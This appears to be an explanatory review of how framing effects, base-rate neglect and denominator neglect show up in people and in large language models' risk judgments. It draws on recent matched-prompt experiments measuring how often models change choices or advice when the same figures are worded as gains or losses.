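# Framing effects, base-rate neglect and denominator neglect in language models' own judgments

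## What are these three biases, and how is a language model tested for them?

Framing effects, base-rate neglect and denominator neglect are three errors that people make when they judge risks from numbers. A framing effect occurs when someone's choice or rating changes because the same facts are worded differently. Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to the base rate, which is how common something is in the relevant population. Denominator neglect means judging a ratio by its numerator, so that 9 in 100 looks like a better chance than 1 in 10. Psychologists documented these errors in people between the 1970s and the 1990s.

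Researchers have since given the same kinds of problem to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People ask these models whether to take a treatment or make an investment, and whether a statistic in an article holds up. If a model's answer changes with how a figure is phrased, two people with the same facts can get different advice. The experiments below test the model's own judgment, not how its phrasing influences readers.

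### Framing: one disease, two descriptions

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to pick one of two programs against it. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first program, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Both groups faced the same two programs, because saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 dead. The two programs also save the same number of people on average.

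In the first group 72% took the sure program. In the second, 22% did. The usual measure of this shift is the framing gap:

framing gap = % choosing the sure option under gain wording − % choosing it under loss wording

The gap here is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. A positive gap means that people choose the sure program more often when outcomes are described as lives saved than when they are described as lives lost. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They explained it with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favors the sure program. Losing 400 for certain feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, which favors the gamble.

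Neither program is the correct choice, because an official can defend being either cautious or bold. The problem arises when the same official's choice depends on the wording. Tversky and Kahneman showed that this can cost money. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most of them, 73%, chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better either way. When another 86 people saw the two pairs already combined, all of them chose the better one.

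The two versions of the disease problem may not be fully equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, and a reader who took it to mean *at least* 200 would have a decent reason to choose differently than in the other version. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, raise this concern about their own outbreak scenario, where one version mentions only the people saved and the other only the deaths.

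The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing because it offers a choice between a sure option and a gamble. Attribute framing states a single figure in two ways, such as 90% survival and 10% mortality, which makes it easier to ensure that both versions mean the same thing. For example, *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) pairs a 60% chance of a favorable outcome with a 40% chance of not getting it, which nobody can reasonably read as different facts.

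### Base rates: the positive mammogram

Base-rate problems do have a right answer, and Bayes' rule supplies it. Write H for the hypothesis (the woman has cancer) and D for the evidence (her mammogram is positive). Then

P(H given D) = P(D given H) × P(H) / [P(D given H) × P(H) + P(D given not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the base rate. The denominator is the total probability of a positive result, whether true or false.

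*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* (Binder, Krauss and colleagues, 2018) works through the best-known example. One percent of women in a screening group have breast cancer. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers, but also comes back positive for 9.6% of women without cancer. The proportion of all the women who have cancer and test positive is 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008. The proportion who test positive without having cancer is 0.096 × 0.99, or about 0.095. The probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer is therefore 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.095), or about 7.8%. Most of the physicians to whom David Eddy gave a problem of this kind estimated between 70% and 80%.

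The same calculation is much easier in whole numbers. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 test positive. That makes about 1,030 positive results, 80 of them correct. According to a meta-analysis that Binder and colleagues cite, people solve about 4% of such problems when they are stated in probabilities and 24% when they are stated in counts like these.

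A wrong answer to a Bayes problem is not always base-rate neglect, so the tester has to look at what the answer was. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, describe an early study that told physicians about a disease affecting 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false-positive rate, then asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have the disease. The right answer is about 2% if the test never misses a case, which the question left unstated. Only 18% of the physicians gave that answer. Another 45% answered 95%, which is the result of subtracting 5 from 100 and ignoring the base rate of 1 in 1,000. But Johnson and Tubau also point out that typical errors change with the format of the question, and that people often report the base rate alone and ignore the test result, which gives the base rate too much weight.

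### Denominators: half of what?

Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. There are three standard ways to report that.

- The relative risk reduction is the fall as a share of the starting risk: (0.002 − 0.001) / 0.002 = 50%.
- The absolute risk reduction is the fall in percentage points: 0.2% − 0.1% = 0.1 point.
- The number needed to treat is one divided by the absolute reduction: 1 / 0.001 = 1,000. A thousand people must take the drug for one of them to benefit.

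*Relative risk reduction*, an article about the reporting of vaccine trials, compares this case with a fall from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100. The relative reduction is again 50%, but the absolute reduction is ten times as large, and by the same formula only 100 people need treatment for one to benefit. Zacher, Berger-Höger and colleagues explain in *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* (2022) that individuals therefore cannot judge the benefit directly from the relative figure alone, though both laypeople and health professionals tend to find it more convincing than the absolute figure.

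Anyone who knows the starting risk can convert each of the three figures into the others. Without it, "cuts deaths by 50%" is compatible with almost any absolute benefit. So if both versions of a prompt state the starting risk and a model rates the drug higher when the prompt gives the benefit as "50%", that is a framing effect. If one version gives only the 50%, the two prompts contain different facts, and a higher rating could be a sensible guess about the unknown starting risk. That second design can only show whether the model notices that the starting risk is missing.

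The correct answer is less open to dispute when people choose between two ratios. In *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994) offered people $1 for drawing a red jelly bean and let them pick the bowl. When one bowl had 1 red bean in 10 and the other had 9 in 100, 61% preferred the larger bowl, and 40% still did when it had only 7 in 100. Dale, Rudski and colleagues (2007), who report these figures in *Innumeracy and incentives*, objected that the larger bowl was always the worse bet in these experiments, so anyone who answered carelessly would have looked biased.

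Dale and colleagues ran 300 rounds per person with urns of 10 and 100 marbles, and made the large urn slightly worse in about half the rounds and slightly better in the rest. Participants chose correctly 59.0% of the time when the small urn was better and 75.5% of the time when the large one was. Carelessness alone would have produced equal rates, so the difference of 16.5 points is the bias toward the bigger numerator. People also chose wrongly about a quarter of the time when the bias favored the correct urn, so denominator neglect doesn't explain all the errors. If the small urn had been better in every round, all the errors would have looked like denominator neglect.

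### The matched-prompt test

Tversky and Kahneman needed two groups of students, because anyone who had answered the first version might recognize the second. A language model that starts a new conversation has no record of the last one, so an experimenter can give both versions to the same model hundreds of times. In a matched-prompt test, the experimenter writes versions that state the same facts and differ only in the wording under study, sends each version many times in fresh conversations, and compares the answers.

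Testers need to ask each version of a question repeatedly because single answers to different versions could differ by chance. A model writes its answer one fragment of text at a time. At each step it computes probabilities for the next fragment, and the software uses them to select one. A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. At zero, the software nearly always takes the most likely fragment, while at higher values the same prompt can produce different answers.

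Chandramouli and Gernand ran every version of their scenarios 30 times under each condition, at a temperature of 1.0. They shuffled which option came first so that a preference for "Option A" couldn't be mistaken for a framing effect. Their original outbreak and reserve-fund scenarios used only gain wording, and their storm and wildfire scenarios used only loss wording, so a difference between the two sets might have come from the topics rather than the framing. They therefore wrote a mirrored version of each scenario, with the same facts in the opposite frame.

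Zhang and colleagues test models on advice instead of gambles. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and consumer law, put four different probabilities into each, and phrased each result as a gain, as a loss and neutrally, for a total of 2,880 prompts. A program checked that each pair of probabilities added up to 100%, and two people checked that no version contained extra alarming or reassuring detail. The model answers yes, no or uncertain, and the researchers count how often its answer changes between the gain and loss wordings.

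A count like that means little on its own. If a model says yes in half its runs whatever the wording, two runs will give different answers half the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected three answers to each version in a follow-up with three models and measured how often a model's answers to identical wording differed. This repeat baseline was 7.12% of comparisons, against 34.32% when one answer came from the gain version and the other from the loss version. Run-to-run variation can't account for a difference of that size.

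When there are only two possible answers, the rate of disagreement across wordings exceeds the average rate within a wording by the square of the framing gap. Suppose the model picks the sure option with probability p under gain wording and q under loss wording, and that runs are independent. Two runs of the gain version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two runs of the loss version with probability 2q(1 − q), and one run of each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (p − q)². If a model had the human shares of 72% and 22%, its answers would differ about 62% of the time across wordings and an average of about 37% of the time within a wording, a difference of 25 points, or 0.5 squared.

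A framing gap of 10 points therefore adds only one point of disagreement when the answers are noisy, so a count of changed answers can miss a small but steady effect. But the framing gap, averaged over many scenarios, can be near zero if loss wording makes the model take more risk in some and less in others, so a careful study would report both measures.

Repeating a prompt shows only how much a model's answers vary for that exact wording. Paraphrasing the prompt can also change the answers, even when the frame and substance stay the same, so both teams added paraphrases.

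### Wrong answers, inconsistent answers and human errors

These tests can show that a model is wrong, that it is inconsistent, or that it errs in the same direction as people, and one of these can be true without the others. In the mammogram problem, a model that answers 40% to both the percentage version and the count version is consistent but wrong. If it answers 7.8% to the counts and 80% to the percentages, it is inconsistent, and the 80% is also the typical human mistake. A model that answers 1% repeats the base rate and ignores the test result, so it errs in the opposite direction from people. The disease problem has no right answer, so the only fault it can reveal is inconsistency. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that their measure covers only consistency, since a model can give consistent advice that is bad.

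Early studies of language models often found errors that didn't look human. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave twelve reasoning problems from psychology to seven models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2. They asked each problem ten times, starting fresh each time, and recorded whether each wrong answer matched the bias the problem was designed to expose. GPT-3.5 gave 79 wrong answers out of 120, and 26 of those matched the bias. For GPT-4, 5 of 23 wrong answers did. Human-like errors made up less than 40% of the wrong answers in all seven models. The same model would also solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next, and a repeat baseline measures this variation.

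In one example, the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch. The smallest Llama 2 model wrote that staying loses and switching wins, but concluded that switching makes no difference. Many people reach the same conclusion, though rarely from those premises.

Two things make this result harder to interpret. First, some of the errors unlike those people make were failures of calculation. The two smaller Llama 2 models never solved a problem that involved arithmetic, and a model that can't multiply has little opportunity to show base-rate neglect. Second, the problems are well known, so some of GPT-4's success may have been recall. It named the Monty Hall problem in nine of ten runs of the classic version and in none of the version with added hints. The possibility of recall is a reason to test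 models on newly written scenarios.

Only one of the twelve problems, which came in two versions, required Bayes' rule to calculate a probability. It described an HIV test that gives one true positive and one false positive in every 10,000 people, so someone who tests positive has about a 50% chance of being infected. Every model except those in the Llama 2 family did better when the problem was rewritten in counts, much as people do. None of the problems described the same facts as both gains and losses, and none asked for a choice between two ratios.

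## Do models choose differently when the same gamble is worded as saving or as losing?

Models that answer without an extended reasoning step choose differently when the same gamble is worded as saving or as losing, and the shift is often larger than in people. In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand collected 11,519 choices from six such models. When the prompt contained only the scenario, loss wording lowered each model's share of sure choices by 27 to 79 percentage points, compared with 50 points among Tversky and Kahneman's student participants.

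Earlier studies also found framing effects, with Binz and Schulz reporting one in GPT-3 in 2023 and Echterhoff and colleagues finding framing among several biases in language models in 2024. Those studies mostly gave a model a short, fixed text and recorded its answer. Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read more about the options before choosing.

### Four scenarios in two wordings

Each scenario puts 600 of something at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of municipal equipment in a storm, or hectares of forest in a wildfire. The sure option keeps 200, and the gamble keeps either all 600 or none. In the outbreak and the storm, the gamble has a 1-in-3 chance of keeping everything, so both options keep 200 on average. In the fund and the wildfire, the text gives the chance only as between 10% and 50%. The gamble keeps between 60 and 300 on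 average, depending on the chance the reader assumes, and 180 at the midpoint of 30%.

As in the disease problem, neither option is wrong, so the test can only expose a model whose choice changes with the wording.

The table shows the share of sure choices when the model was given only the scenario, followed by the framing gap at each stage of the experiment. Every topic appears once in each frame, so each model has 120 runs per frame. Chandramouli and Gernand calculated the gaps before rounding, so one gap differs by one percentage point from the difference between the percentages shown.

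| Model | Sure choices, gain wording | Sure choices, loss wording | Gap, scenario only | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

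GPT-4.1 took the sure option in all 120 of its gain-worded runs and in 46 of its 120 loss-worded runs. Llama 4 Maverick took it 101 times under gain wording and 6 times under loss wording. All six models usually took the sure option under gain wording, so they differed mostly in how often they gambled under loss wording.

Rewording a scenario also changed the size of the framing gap, even when the numbers and the frame stayed the same. Across each original scenario and its two paraphrases, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A single scenario in a single wording is therefore a poor measure of the effect's size.

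These results cover only direct answers from 2024 and 2025 models, because the prompts asked for a single letter, A or B, and the experimenters switched off Gemini's thinking step. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found that reasoning models were insensitive to whether a money gamble was presented as a gain or a loss, but its loss versions replace winning money with losing it, so the outcome changes as well as the wording.

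### Reading more before choosing

In the remaining runs, the model could read more before it answered. Each scenario came with seven cards. Two were titled Benefits and Worst case, and the other five covered side effects, cost, reliability, timing and the people affected. On every card, one line described the sure option and another described the gamble. The model first saw the scenario and the card titles, and picked which cards to read, up to a limit of two, three or four. It then read those cards and answered A or B. In nearly every run, it picked as many cards as the limit allowed.

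All six gaps were smaller with two cards than with none. Chandramouli and Gernand had set a threshold of 10 points and counted a gap as small only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within that threshold. Two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit met this criterion: GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two. Qwen3's gap rose back to 10 points as the card limit increased, and GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none.

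The design doesn't support the conclusion that more information makes most models less sensitive to wording, because the answer format also changed. With no cards, a model answered in one turn, while with cards it first made a selection and answered in a second turn. Some of the drop in the gap from zero to two cards may come from this change. From two to four cards the format stayed the same, and the gap fell by 7 to 13 points in four models but rose by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

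The cards also favor the sure option. In the outbreak, for example, the gamble takes two weeks longer to work and has unknown side effects. In the fund and the wildfire, the Worst case card describes the gamble's failure as "likely". Only the Benefits card gives a reason to gamble, and the models opened Worst case in at least 90% of runs at the three- and four-card limits. With no cards, four of the six models already chose the sure option at least 97% of the time under gain wording, so for them a shift toward the sure option could show up almost only under loss wording. If the cards led GPT-4.1 to drop half its gambles for reasons unrelated to the wording, its sure choices would stay at 100% under gain wording and rise from 38% to 69% under loss wording. Its gap would halve even though it was as sensitive to the wording as before.

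Under loss wording, GPT-4o-mini chose the sure option 60% of the time with two cards but only 34% with four, even though most of what it read was unfavorable to the gamble. The experiment doesn't show why.

### The 198 students

Chandramouli and Gernand gave the original scenarios and the same cards to 198 students at Penn State, who made 792 decisions. When students opened no cards or one card, they chose the sure option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. The gap before rounding was 19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 30. It was −4 points after two or three cards and 6 points after all four, but those intervals were too wide to tell whether any gap remained.

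This looks like the models' pattern, but it is weak evidence that reading more reduces framing effects in people. The students chose how many cards to open, so those who read more may have differed in other ways. They also always saw the outbreak and the fund first, worded as gains, and the storm and the wildfire last, worded as losses. They opened all four cards in 54% of the gain-worded decisions and 34% of the loss-worded ones, possibly because they were tired by the end.

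Across all decisions, regardless of how many cards they had opened, students chose the sure option 67% of the time under gain wording and 56% under loss wording. This 11-point gap isn't affected by which students chose to read more, but topic and order could still explain some or all of it. The students' gaps can't be compared directly with the models' because only the models saw every topic in both frames.

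### Does "200 saved" mean "at least 200"?

All this assumes that it is inconsistent to choose differently when the wording changes, which the psychologist David Mandel disputes for people. In everyday language a number often sets a minimum, so someone who says they have $20 to lend may well have more. If a reader of the disease problem takes both numbers this way, "200 saved" means that between 200 and 600 people live, and "400 die" means that between 0 and 200 live. The gamble saves 200 on average in both versions, so the sure program is better than the gamble under gain wording and worse under loss wording. A reader who switches from the sure program to the gamble when the wording changes from gains to losses is then trying to save the most people.

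*Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes an experiment in which Mandel asked people how they had read the number in a similar problem about a war-torn region. Of those asked, 64% had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as "at least". In another condition, he gave the sure option in full, stating that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not. The share reading the number as "at least" fell to 24%, and the wording no longer affected people's choices.

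Other experiments with people suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. In an earlier test, Mandel added the word "exactly" to the disease problem, and the gap fell from 32 points (58% against 26%) to 16 (59% against 43%). With about 38 people in each group, that drop was not statistically significant. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the test with "exactly" included and about 98 people per group, and found a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn used the same word in his classes, where 63% chose the certain option when it was worded as saving 200 people and 25% chose it when it was worded as letting 400 die.

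Filling in the missing half of the description doesn't reliably remove the effect either. It did in most earlier studies, but the effect persisted in a much larger test of 1,697 American adults, which DeKay (2026) reports in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*. DeKay made the groups that saw full descriptions especially large because an earlier hint that the effect persists came from only 97 people. DeKay concludes from the research as a whole that an ambiguous description of the sure option may be enough to produce a framing effect, but the effect doesn't seem to depend on it.

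Mandel's objection applies to Chandramouli and Gernand's scenario-only runs. The outbreak text gives the number saved "for certain" but leaves out the other 400, so a model could read it as "at least 200, for certain". Two of the eight paraphrases contain the word "exactly", but Chandramouli and Gernand don't analyze them separately. They also never asked a model how it had read the number.

The cards offer a better test of the "at least" reading because they state the part of the outcome that the wording leaves out. Under gain wording, the Worst case card adds that 400 people are not saved. Under loss wording, the Benefits card adds that 200 are saved. With four cards allowed, GPT-4o-mini opened Benefits in 86% of its runs and Worst case in 95%, so it saw both parts in at least 81%. Its gap was still 66 points. Llama 4 Maverick saw both in at least 84% of its runs and still had a gap of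 32 points. An "at least" reading can hardly explain gaps of that size.

GPT-4.1 shows the reverse pattern. When allowed two cards, it opened Benefits in only 12% of its runs, so under loss wording it seldom read that 200 would be kept. Yet its framing gap had already dropped from 62 points to 11. The cards must have narrowed the gap mostly in some other way, and one obvious possible explanation is that they lean toward the sure option.

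Money problems are less ambiguous. In a 1979 question from Kahneman and Tversky, people first imagine receiving $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. They then imagine receiving $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both sure options leave them with $1,500, and both gambles leave them with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the sure option in the first case and the gamble in the second.

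Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave classic questions of this kind to twelve models from 2023 and 2024. On the six questions about preferences, Claude 3 Opus matched the typical human answer four times and the older Claude 2 once. These six questions also cover other departures from standard decision theory, so the counts don't measure how much wording changed the models' choices. The two halves of the question above also differ in more than wording, and someone who cares about each gain or loss separately, not only about the final sum, has a reason to answer them differently.

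### What a choice of words can reveal

A speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions can itself give a listener information. A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation probably thinks better of it than one who says that 10% die. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, call two frames information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which frame the speaker used. They argue that a framing effect can be called irrational only if the frames are equivalent in this stronger sense, not just logically equivalent.

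*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* distinguishes errors, which break a rational norm in the laboratory, from mistakes, which are poor performance in the conditions where people normally decide. A habit of looking for hints in the wording can produce errors in an experiment where the hints are uninformative and still serve people well elsewhere.

A language model could have picked up the same habit, since it learned from text whose writers chose their frames for reasons. This objection applies at least partly to every experiment here. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote every scenario in both frames, so the frame carried no information about which option was better, but the model had no way of knowing that. They did tell the model in their prompts that it was a participant in a decision-making study, which should weaken the inference. They could also have told it that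 a coin toss had picked the wording. If the gap then vanished, the model had probably been treating the wording as a hint.

The loss wording of the disease problem may hint that the writer dislikes the sure option, because it gives only the bad half of that option's outcome but both the good and bad outcomes of the gamble. But the text already states what each option would do, so a model could infer only the writer's opinion from this difference. GPT-4.1 would have to give that opinion enormous weight to go from never gambling to gambling in 62% of runs. The models that saw both the good and bad halves of the sure option on the cards had less reason to infer an opinion, and two of them still had large gaps between the two wordings.

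The argument is stronger for advice, where a person quotes a single figure and asks what to do. In that setting, Zhang and colleagues found that the recommendation changed category in 32.4% of their matched sets. The "at least" reading doesn't apply to their paired percentages, but Sher and McKenzie's objection does, since people who ask about the chance of failure may be showing what worries them. Whether a model should respond to that worry is debatable. A change in recommendation can't be justified this way when the figure comes from a press release, because the wording then reflects what the press office wanted readers to think.

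### Famous problems in the training data

The disease problem is one of the best-known experiments in psychology, so a model's training data probably contains many descriptions of it, including the percentages of people who chose each option. This can distort a test in either direction. A model might reproduce the human pattern because those descriptions pair "400 people will die" with choosing the gamble. Or it might recognize the problem and answer consistently, then answer inconsistently on a new problem with the same structure.

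Familiarity with the original problem may explain some of the remaining gap in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment. With cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o chose the sure option in at least 96% of runs in every scenario except the outbreak described in deaths, where they chose it in 73% and 66% of runs, respectively. That scenario closely resembles the original problem, so the models may have been matching a familiar text. The explicit mention of deaths may also have affected their choices, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Familiarity doesn't explain the results for GPT-4o-mini, which gambled most often in the reserve-fund scenario under loss wording, taking the sure option in only 19 of 90 runs.

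In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested TypeSafe's model Jev on a famous version of the problem and an edited one. Jev returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of written text. Its choices showed almost no framing effect. In the famous version, it chose the sure option in all 500 gain-worded runs and in 485 of 500 loss-worded ones, a gap of 3 percentage points. In the edited version, it chose the sure option in all 1,000 runs.

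In the famous version, loss wording raised the probability that Jev assigned to choosing the gamble by 34 percentage points on average, just short of what would usually change its choice. In the edited version, loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points. A general tendency to gamble when facing losses should have raised it in both versions, so the human-like shift may be specific to the famous text. One edited scenario can't prove this, because the edit may have changed something else that affects Jev's answers.

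The same study gives a clear example of the second kind of distortion. The well-known Linda problem asks whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. People often choose the second, although two things can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is by itself. Jev answered the original problem correctly in all 500 runs but answered an adapted version incorrectly in all 500.

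Writing new scenarios avoids the problem of familiarity but makes it harder to keep the facts the same. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models new stories with three options each, all with the same average payoff. In a story about a championship game, the models chose the riskiest play 86% of the time in the loss version and 1% of the time in the gain version. The effect reversed in a story about changing careers, where they chose the safest option 87% of the time in the loss version and 42% of the time in the gain version. In a story about a business merger, choices hardly differed between the two versions. When Payne replaced the stories with bare mathematical notation for two of the models, the effect disappeared.

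These are not pure framing effects. In the gain version of the championship story the game is tied, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, which gives the coach a good reason to take a big risk. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, argues that when two descriptions aren't equivalent, nothing valid follows about framing effects or rationality. Payne's results do show that a model's willingness to take risks depends heavily on the kind of story, which is a good reason not to rely on a single scenario.

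Chandramouli and Gernand's storm and wildfire scenarios are new stories, but they keep the famous problem's 600 units, guaranteed third and all-or-nothing gamble. They were the only loss-worded scenarios in the original set, and neither mentions a death. With no cards to read, all six models still had a gap of at least 23 points in that set. Topic could have contributed, since the gain-worded scenarios were about people and money. But the gap was also at least 23 points in every model in the mirrored set, which swaps the topics between the gain and loss wordings.

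## Does advice change when a success rate is restated as a failure rate?

Language models often give different advice when a prompt states the chance of failure instead of the chance of success, but they rarely switch between yes and no. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models and found that the recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of matched sets. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of sets, and all the other changes were to or from "uncertain".

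### An $8,000 investment, described twice

In one of the 240 scenarios, someone is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Both end by asking "What should I do?" The model makes a recommendation, rates the risk and its own confidence from 1 to 5, and adds a short explanation. Every scenario appears with success chances of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

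This produced 6,644 complete sets, each for one scenario at one probability given to one model. In 1,301 of them, the answer was "uncertain" under gain wording and "no" under loss wording. In another 681, it went from "yes" to "uncertain". Only 129 sets changed to or from "uncertain" in the opposite direction, and 42 switched between "yes" and "no". Of the changes involving "uncertain", 94% made the advice less favorable under loss wording, compared with the roughly half expected if wording had no effect.

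The most common effect of loss wording was to turn an undecided answer into advice against the action. The wording didn't make the models more hesitant overall, and their average confidence rating rose by 0.35 points.

The table shows how often each model's recommendation changed, how often it switched between yes and no, and how much higher the model rated the risk under loss wording.

| Model | Recommendation changed | Switched between yes and no | Increase in rated risk |
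|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation almost twice as often as any other model, and without it the average would be about 27%.

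The order of the other models is less reliable. In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and gave them to three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 14.1% of comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0%, which reverses their order in the table. The overall effect was more consistent, as changing the wording still produced almost five times as much disagreement as repeating the same prompt. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced changes between versions from 34.2% to 6.7%.

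Loss wording raised the risk rating most when success was unlikely. The average increase was 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success, 0.29 at 40%, 0.21 at 60% and 0.11 at 80%. The loss version restates a 20% chance of success as an 80% chance of not succeeding, and the number it gives shrinks as success becomes more likely. The models may be reacting partly to the size of that number, even though they could work out the chance of success by subtraction.

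The effect of loss wording on confidence ratings also depended on the odds, with ratings rising by 0.79 points at a 20% chance of success and falling by 0.14 points at 80%. This would make sense if loss wording mostly changes "uncertain" to "no" when the odds are poor and "yes" to "uncertain" when they are good, but the published changes in recommendation aren't broken down by probability.

A model's risk score could change without any visible difference in its advice, so three people rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which model or wording had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they judged that responses to loss wording made the action sound riskier than responses to gain wording did (an average of 3.51 versus 3.24) and steered the user more firmly (3.55 versus 3.23). They found no reliable difference in how certain the responses sounded.

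Some of the difference between these ratings could be a framing effect on the raters, because a model's explanation may repeat the figure from its prompt. A rater could then read about a 60% chance of success in one response and a 40% chance of failure in the other. The raters also agreed only moderately with one another.

### Is it the failure rate or the word "not"?

Every loss prompt in the benchmark contains the words "will not lead to", and no gain prompt does, so the two versions differ in negation as well as in the outcome they mention. Experiments on people sometimes use such pairs too. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* illustrates attribute framing with the chance of getting better and the chance of *not* getting better. But language models often mishandle negation, so "not" could change their answers for reasons unrelated to how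 people respond to losses.

Zhang and colleagues' risk ratings are strong evidence that overlooking the word "not" isn't the main reason models rate risk higher under loss wording. Suppose an investment has a 20% chance of success, which the loss version states as an 80% chance that it will not succeed. A model that missed the "not" would read this as an 80% chance of success and rate the investment as *less* risky than under gain wording. At an 80% chance of success, the same mistake would make the investment look much riskier. The actual increase in rated risk was largest at 20% and smallest at 80%, the opposite of what this mistake would produce. Overlooking "not" should also cause many switches between yes and no, and those were rare.

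Another possibility is that the model interprets the sentence correctly, but "not" makes it sound more discouraging. This would shift the advice in the direction Zhang and colleagues observed, and their experiment can't rule it out. But if this were the only cause, rated risk might increase by a similar amount at every probability. The increase was about five times as large at 20% as at 80%, so the number probably matters too.

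Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, measured sensitivity to negation more directly. They gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, each followed by a proposal to accept or reject. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. He has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. One version proposes that he should rob it, and another that he should not. A model that rejects the first proposal would normally accept the second.

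The four smallest downloadable models often rejected both proposals, agreeing on average with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time. The eight American commercial models were much more consistent, agreeing with "should" 25% of the time and with "should not" 66% of the time. The two figures don't have to add up to 100%, because someone who thinks an action is optional can reject both proposals. But human coders found only one response that took this position in a sample of 198.

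Elkins and Chun also scored each model from 0 to 1 by how much its implied support for the action varied across four versions of the proposal. A score of 0 means the wording made no difference. Two of the versions changed more than the negation, and the forced choice between agreeing and disagreeing exaggerated the swings. Of 102 sampled responses that counted as support for the action, human coders judged that 39 didn't support it. The scores are therefore better read as upper limits on how much the models' views changed.

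Gemini 3 Flash is the only model in both studies. Its negation score was 0.18, or 0.07 after a correction for chance variation, the lowest corrected score of the 16 models. Yet it changed its recommendation in 23.4% of Zhang and colleagues' matched sets, slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a negation score of 0.42. If trouble with negation caused most of the changes in advice, Gemini 3 Flash should have changed its advice much less often than the other models. But it had the smallest increase in rated risk, so negation may still account for some of the effect in other models.

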